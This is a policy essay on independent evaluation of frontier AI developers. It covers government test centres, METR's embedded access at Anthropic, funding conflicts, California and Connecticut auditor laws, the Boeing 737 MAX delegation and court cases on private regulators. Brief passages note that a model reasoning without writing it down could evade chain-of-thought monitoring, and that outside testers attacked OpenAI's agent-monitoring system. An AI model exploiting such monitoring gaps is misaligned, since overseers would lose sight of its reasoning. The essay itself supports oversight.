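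The centre has an agreement of this kind with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested roughly 30 models. The best answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

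This gave the centre a test it might have struggled to pay for. But Scale sells testing services and told FedScoop it could easily build more tests for the government, so it has a commercial interest in the partnership. Meta, which develops its own models, bought about 49% of Scale in 2025. The government can limit the effect of these interests by choosing the subjects, as it did here, and by checking Scale's scores itself.

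### Access that a developer can refuse

In agreements dating from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American centre access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute at the same time, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

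Developers often give the American centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its filters. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. An official with the right clearance can judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would help a foreign army, but a chemist at a charity may be unable to because the relevant facts are secret.

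The 2024 agreements were memorandums of understanding, which courts usually won't enforce. If a developer handed over a model the day before launch, the testers could complain but couldn't delay the release. The European Commission could fine a developer for obstructing its evaluation, but the British and American bodies would have to persuade another part of government to act.

METR has even less to bargain with, but it has gained more access over time. It once had only informal arrangements for testing models before release, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no access commitments yet. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),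 the study involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

Companies give METR access partly because it keeps their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on a model know which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions can't eliminate the risk of a breach. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

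### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered embedded evaluators

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced the most detailed terms on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

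They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (how a model is built). The first two exclusions protect other people's privacy and Anthropic's ability to get legal advice. The exclusion for architecture is more troublesome. Developers monitor some models by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. If a new design let a model reason more without writing it down, this monitoring would catch less, and an evaluator would need to know about the design to understand why.

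METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

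In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the company had redacted from the public version, and it tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This showed readers which conclusions they could not check themselves.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute.

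Some secrecy about biological weapons is sensible, but Anthropic could redact the sensitive details without having the power to block a whole report. If a company can block publication, the public can't infer anything from an absence of critical reports.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators. METR uses its own money, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. It also describes an open letter from a group of evaluators, which said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

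Accenture fails that test. It also seems to fail the standard, reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Accenture may still find real problems, and a large consulting firm can supply more staff than a charity. But its managers know that criticising Anthropic might hurt the two companies' joint business.

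OpenAI's arrangements with METR have been narrower so far. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. This is useful, but testers who leave after three weeks can't see whether OpenAI fixes what they found.

As the Associated Press points out, both companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, because no law requires the companies to have evaluators. METR's right to publish partly makes up for this. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic's customers and shareholders might want an explanation. A fixed term and a long notice period would give METR more protection, because Anthropic could not end the arrangement just as METR began to investigate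 something embarrassing.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The evaluators do work inside the company as bank examiners do, but the comparison overstates their power, because a bank can't choose its examiners, withhold documents from them or send them home. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can still investigate a few questions well, provided their reports also state what they had no time to examine.

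### Whose money leaves a tester most independent?

METR refuses payment from AI companies, and it no longer accepts donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these supplied less than half its funding. The newer rule is better, because an engineer with shares in her employer can lose money from an unfavorable report even if she makes no decisions.

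Philanthropic funding also creates conflicts of interest, though less direct ones. METR's page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Nothing suggests that he has tried to influence METR's findings, and METR has many other donors, including several large ones, so it can risk displeasing one of them. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

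Donors also influence what a charity studies. METR concentrates on loss of control, which its founders and supporters consider urgent. Someone more worried that AI will treat disabled job applicants unfairly has no vote on its priorities.

Taxpayers' representatives can change a public body's priorities, but a minister can also change them for political reasons. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US administration hired a director for its centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. The centre has since stopped publishing its research, and its officials have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the officials would move there.

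This closeness may bring the centre more influence and money, as some people think. But a test result that only the White House sees doesn't help a hospital choose a model, and officials may be reluctant to criticise companies the President has just praised. State funding makes a tester independent of developers. The tester also needs legal protection for its director and a duty to publish if it is to be independent of the government, and neither government body has a statute that provides them.

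Even governments can depend on industry. Britain's new biosecurity initiative, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits cost the developers less than their stated value, and the scientists need the models to do their work. But if the initiative concluded that one of those models was too dangerous to use, it might have to give up much of its support.

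Testers who accept industry money can reasonably defend doing so. A body that refuses it may have too few staff to be useful, and developers may prefer to open their systems to a contractor they know and can sue for leaking secrets. But a tester that refuses payment can still get access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and has Anthropic's highest level of access. However, METR is unusually well known and well funded, so a new charity might not get the same terms.

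METR also still depends on the companies. They give it large amounts of free model access, which would otherwise be a considerable expense, and it can't do its most important work without their permission. It has assessed some models without company involvement, but the only ones listed in METR's *Featured Research* are Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Examining an unreleased OpenAI model requires OpenAI's permission. A tester that gives up a developer's money can still lose access by publishing a report the developer dislikes.

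Bank supervision offers a way to take industry money without this danger. National banks in the United States pay most of their federal supervisor's costs through compulsory fees, but a bank that dislikes its examiner can't refuse to pay or hire someone else. AI developers could pay a similar levy into a common fund, and a public body could use it to appoint testers and guarantee them access. A voluntary fund would help less, because a developer could leave it after a bad report. Making the levy and the access compulsory would require a statute.

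## Can a legislature license private bodies to oversee AI developers?

A legislature can license private bodies to oversee AI developers, as long as a public authority supervises them and keeps the final say over anything that binds people who never agreed to take part. California and Connecticut enacted versions of this idea in 2026. Unlike METR, a licensed private tester would get its standing from a statute rather than from the companies it examines, but the laws passed so far would give it little else.

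### Certification in exchange for fewer lawsuits

Supporters call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) turned this into a voluntary bargain. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted the idea in several states.

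Under his proposal, a statute lets the government license private certifiers and supervise them. A developer may choose a certifier and submit to its checks. The certifier decides whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care, meaning that it takes more precautions than the law would otherwise demand. If the developer meets that standard, people harmed by someone who misused its models can no longer sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and similar wrongs. The government can withdraw the licence of a certifier that does its job badly.

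Suppose a fraudster uses a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's savings account. She could sue the fraudster, if she could find him, but not the developer. The state has in effect given up her right to sue the developer in exchange for its extra precautions. People in her position are better off only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

Ball limits the protection to tort claims because he is mainly concerned with physical harm and property loss. Developers would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection statutes. He would have certifiers examine the whole company, since developers update their models almost weekly and a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. He also wants several certifiers, which could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

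Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, identifies a weakness in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. A developer that already takes reasonable care will pay for certification only if it fears courts might hold it liable anyway. The bargain therefore works best when liability law is unpredictable, which gives anyone who wants developers to opt in a reason to leave it that way.

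### What California enacted

When California's SB 813 was introduced in 2025, it was close to Ball's model and would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met a licensed organisation's standards. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no shield. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

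The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

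Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do get a modest benefit in court. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor has examined the system against a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can tell the jury about the audit, but the jury can still find the developer liable.

Judges would probably have admitted most of this evidence without the statute, because it is relevant to whether the company took reasonable care. The provision can also help the person suing, for example if the audit listed a flaw that the developer never fixed.

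Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The bill requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who only tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent probably doesn't have to register.

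Registered auditors can't review their own work or have a business interest that would likely affect their judgement. Their reports must disclose what they did not assess and what evidence they could not get. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit, so an auditor hoping to be hired the following month still has a reason to be lenient.

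To register under AB 1405, auditors must describe their methods and list any qualifications they hold, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse the auditors. The bill gives audited companies no advantage in court. The state can revoke the registration of an auditor that breaks the rules, but only after giving it written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

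California has thus created a supply of auditors but little demand for them. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that California had yet to enact any bill requiring an independent audit of an AI system, despite several attempts. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, and lets the state's Attorney General see the report.

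### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut's pilot runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. The legislature later included the pilot in a second statute, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

Section 33 lets applicants propose many of the standards. Each must describe the risks it will check for, propose an acceptable level of risk, and explain how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. An applicant might propose, for instance, that a medical chatbot give dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations. The department then signs a memorandum with each organisation it approves, setting the scope of the organisation's work and minimum standards for its audits. The IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified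 model if the developer materially changes it.

A developer with a verified model can use the verification as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or damage to property, if the case concerns a risk within the IVO's approved scope. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO had required. Fathom accurately describes the benefit as "evidentiary support in private civil litigation", which is much less protection than Ball proposed.

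The restriction may matter as much as the benefit. A company defending itself against the Attorney General might ordinarily try to show the judge a favourable safety audit, but section 33 bars it from using a verification under the pilot that way.

The state plans to evaluate the pilot too early to learn much about its effect on lawsuits. The department must complete the evaluation by the end of 2028, 18 months after the pilot starts. In that time, an IVO would have to win approval and verify a model, the model would have to harm someone, and the resulting lawsuit would have to reach a jury.

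### The developer pays the certifier

The main objection to these schemes is that developers typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI has also published, argues that this gives certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. One that fails a developer may lose the next contract to a competitor, so the competition that Ball values could lower standards. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can pay the agreed fee for a bad report and hire someone else the following year. The auditors that the White House Accord's signatories promised to hire have the same incentive, and they don't need a licence.

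Leicht draws a parallel with credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to investments backed by risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The sellers of those investments paid for the ratings.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Unlike a certifier, which has already collected its fee, an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage. Developers would still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer would lose money by being lenient.

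This is a better incentive for ordinary harms, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's database. It works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer along with the developer, and insurers have no claims history to help them price such an event. An insurer also pays only when its customer is liable, so a legislature that adopted Ball's shield would weaken the insurer's incentive. Compulsory insurance would also give private companies power over developers, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate.

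### What Boeing shows about delegated safety checks

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on private people for safety checks because it has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft. Federal law allows it to delegate examination and testing to qualified private persons. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work for the FAA, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them.

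Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that as a result the manuals airlines gave their crews did not mention it.

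Congressional investigators found that the employees checking Boeing's work had been under strain. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. This supports AI Frontiers' argument, because people who depend on a company for their income find it hard to delay its product.

The comparison isn't exact, because Boeing's checkers were Boeing employees, while an IVO is a separate organisation that may have enough clients to survive losing one. An IVO that certifies only three or four large developers could survive that loss less easily.

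The second failure in the Boeing case would be a risk even if IVOs had no financial reason to be lenient. The FAA had delegated so much that it no longer knew enough about the aircraft to notice what was missing. Yet the FAA had its own engineers, detailed airworthiness standards and the power to ground a plane, while California's Government Operations Agency starts with none of these for AI. Leicht expects private governance to worsen the government's lack of expertise, since officials who leave the technical work to others have less reason to keep up with it.

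Congress kept delegation after the 737 MAX crashes but tightened it. In December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and barred managers from interfering with them. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. Repairing the system was reasonable, because delegated checks had coexisted with a very good safety record at U.S. airlines for many years. But the repairs depended on a public agency that could do the work itself when it stopped trusting Boeing.

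### Expertise, speed and the power to revoke

Supporters of IVOs reply that governments lack the expertise to do this work. Fathom says private experts can make up for the state's "technical deficit" and keep pace with AI, which legislation cannot do. Specialist firms can pay higher salaries than a state agency can, and they can change a test in a week without waiting for a new regulation.

The case for expertise is strong, but it depends on there being enough experts. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told legislators that the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but a newly licensed IVO would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers that developers, METR and government institutes already compete for.

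The laws themselves weaken the case for speed. Ball estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Private bodies may move quickly once designated, but the state has to select them first, and California gave its agency almost 16 months just to write the criteria for choosing IVOs.

Another reply is that the government can punish a lenient certifier by revoking its licence. Connecticut's commissioner may do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious deficiency in the IVO's methods. An IVO that could lose its whole business over one bad certificate has a strong reason not to issue it.

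That threat works only if officials can recognise bad work before the harm occurs. It is also weaker when there are few certifiers. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most of the world's biggest companies, so regulators have had reason to hesitate before putting another out of business. If Connecticut approved two IVOs and revoked one, the other would have a monopoly.

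Revocation also doesn't take a dangerous model off the market. In Connecticut, a developer may keep selling a model after an IVO suspends its verification. Leicht argues that the prospect of a lawsuit won't deter developers who believe their next model will transform the world. If he is right, only a public body with the power to block a release could stop them.

### Constitutional limits on private power

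American courts have long distinguished between private bodies that help a government and those that govern. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including small mines that had voted against the limits. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those holding the power might have interests opposed to those of the businesses they regulated.

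Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

The hardest recent test of private oversight began in 2020, when Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was unconstitutional because the FTC could reject the Authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC change any rule.

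That satisfied the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, which upheld the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the Authority's power to propose rules but objected to its power to enforce them, because the Authority could investigate a trainer, search his stables and charge him before the FTC had any part in the case. The other two courts thought it was enough that the FTC could review a penalty afterwards and write rules limiting how the Authority enforced the law.

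In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a different scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, under which a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Court found that the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions. Three days later, the Court set aside appeals court rulings on both sides of the horseracing dispute and told those courts to reconsider them in light of that decision. The order reopened the question of the Authority's enforcement powers, so a cautious drafter would write an AI law that could survive the Fifth Circuit's stricter view.

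These cases concern laws passed by Congress. States must also respect the federal guarantee of due process, and their own rules on delegation vary. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for pest control. The court listed eight considerations, including whether a public body can review the private one's decisions, whether the private body has a financial interest in them, and whether the legislature has given it adequate standards.

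The California and Connecticut laws should pass these tests fairly easily, because developers take part voluntarily and a certificate is only one piece of evidence, which a jury can reject. Ball's shield would be more open to challenge, because it would let a private body's judgement bar a victim's claim. A legislature can change tort law, but a court might ask whether any public official had approved the standard that barred the pensioner's claim.

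### Designing a delegation that courts will accept

The standard should come from the legislature or an agency. A statute could tell certifiers to check that a model doesn't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and leave them to design the tests. If the statute told them only to certify "safe" models, the certifiers would be making public policy. Connecticut's approach is acceptable on this view only if the department seriously examines each applicant's definition of acceptable risk before adopting it.

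An agency must also be able to review the private body's actions and substitute its own decision. Under *Sunshine Anthracite*, this power keeps the private body subordinate. The Fifth Circuit's view suggests that review should come before a penalty takes effect, so an IVO that finds a breach should report it to officials and let them decide whether to bring a case.

People affected by an IVO's decisions need somewhere to appeal. A developer that loses its certificate may suspect the IVO favours a competitor, and someone exposed to the risks may think the IVO has been too lenient. AB 1405 lets an auditor contest its removal from California's register. Connecticut's Section 33 has no appeal procedure for a developer that an IVO turns down, though the developer might try another IVO.

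The government must also be able to end the delegation without proving a crime. Connecticut lets its commissioner revoke an approval whenever an IVO's continued participation "would not be in the public interest". This broad power would be fairer with notice and a hearing.

The aviation statute already contained several of these protections when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA could withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason, and anyone affected by a private inspector's decision could ask the FAA to reconsider it. These protections made the delegation lawful, but they could not help while the FAA didn't know anything was wrong.

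### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing

Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and he uses the FAA as a template for AI regulation. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside his essay in June 2026. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, the framework would give developers of the most advanced models six months after the law is enacted to start engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator.

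The evaluator would read the company's latest risk report without redactions, test its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review explaining whether the report was rigorous, whether the company was right to redact parts of it, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's overall risk assessment. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

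Under Ball's proposal, developers volunteer for oversight and receive legal protection in return. Anthropic's proposal would make oversight compulsory, and the passages the committee quotes offer developers no protection from lawsuits. A compulsory scheme would also cover reckless companies that would never volunteer. Anthropic already accepts something similar from METR, so a law would impose burdens on its competitors that it has chosen to bear itself. The details therefore deserve careful examination, although the competitors' customers would benefit too.

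The FRONTIER Act in Congress combines parts of both models. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. The discussion draft that preceded it called for IVO checks twice a year and let the federal licensing body refer problems to the Attorney General. This resembles the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite*, because the private body gathers the facts and public officials decide what to do about them.

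Neither proposal fully answers the objection about payment, since the developer would still engage its own evaluator. Anthropic's framework bars evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and suggests that the government fund them directly or set up a common pool of money. It only proposes "exploring" a licensing system, so it is less definite than the FRONTIER Act about who would decide which evaluators are qualified.

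There is good evidence that a common pool would help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly than those under the old system, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. An AI law could copy the random assignment and the central fund quite easily. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a developer could lose control of its model.
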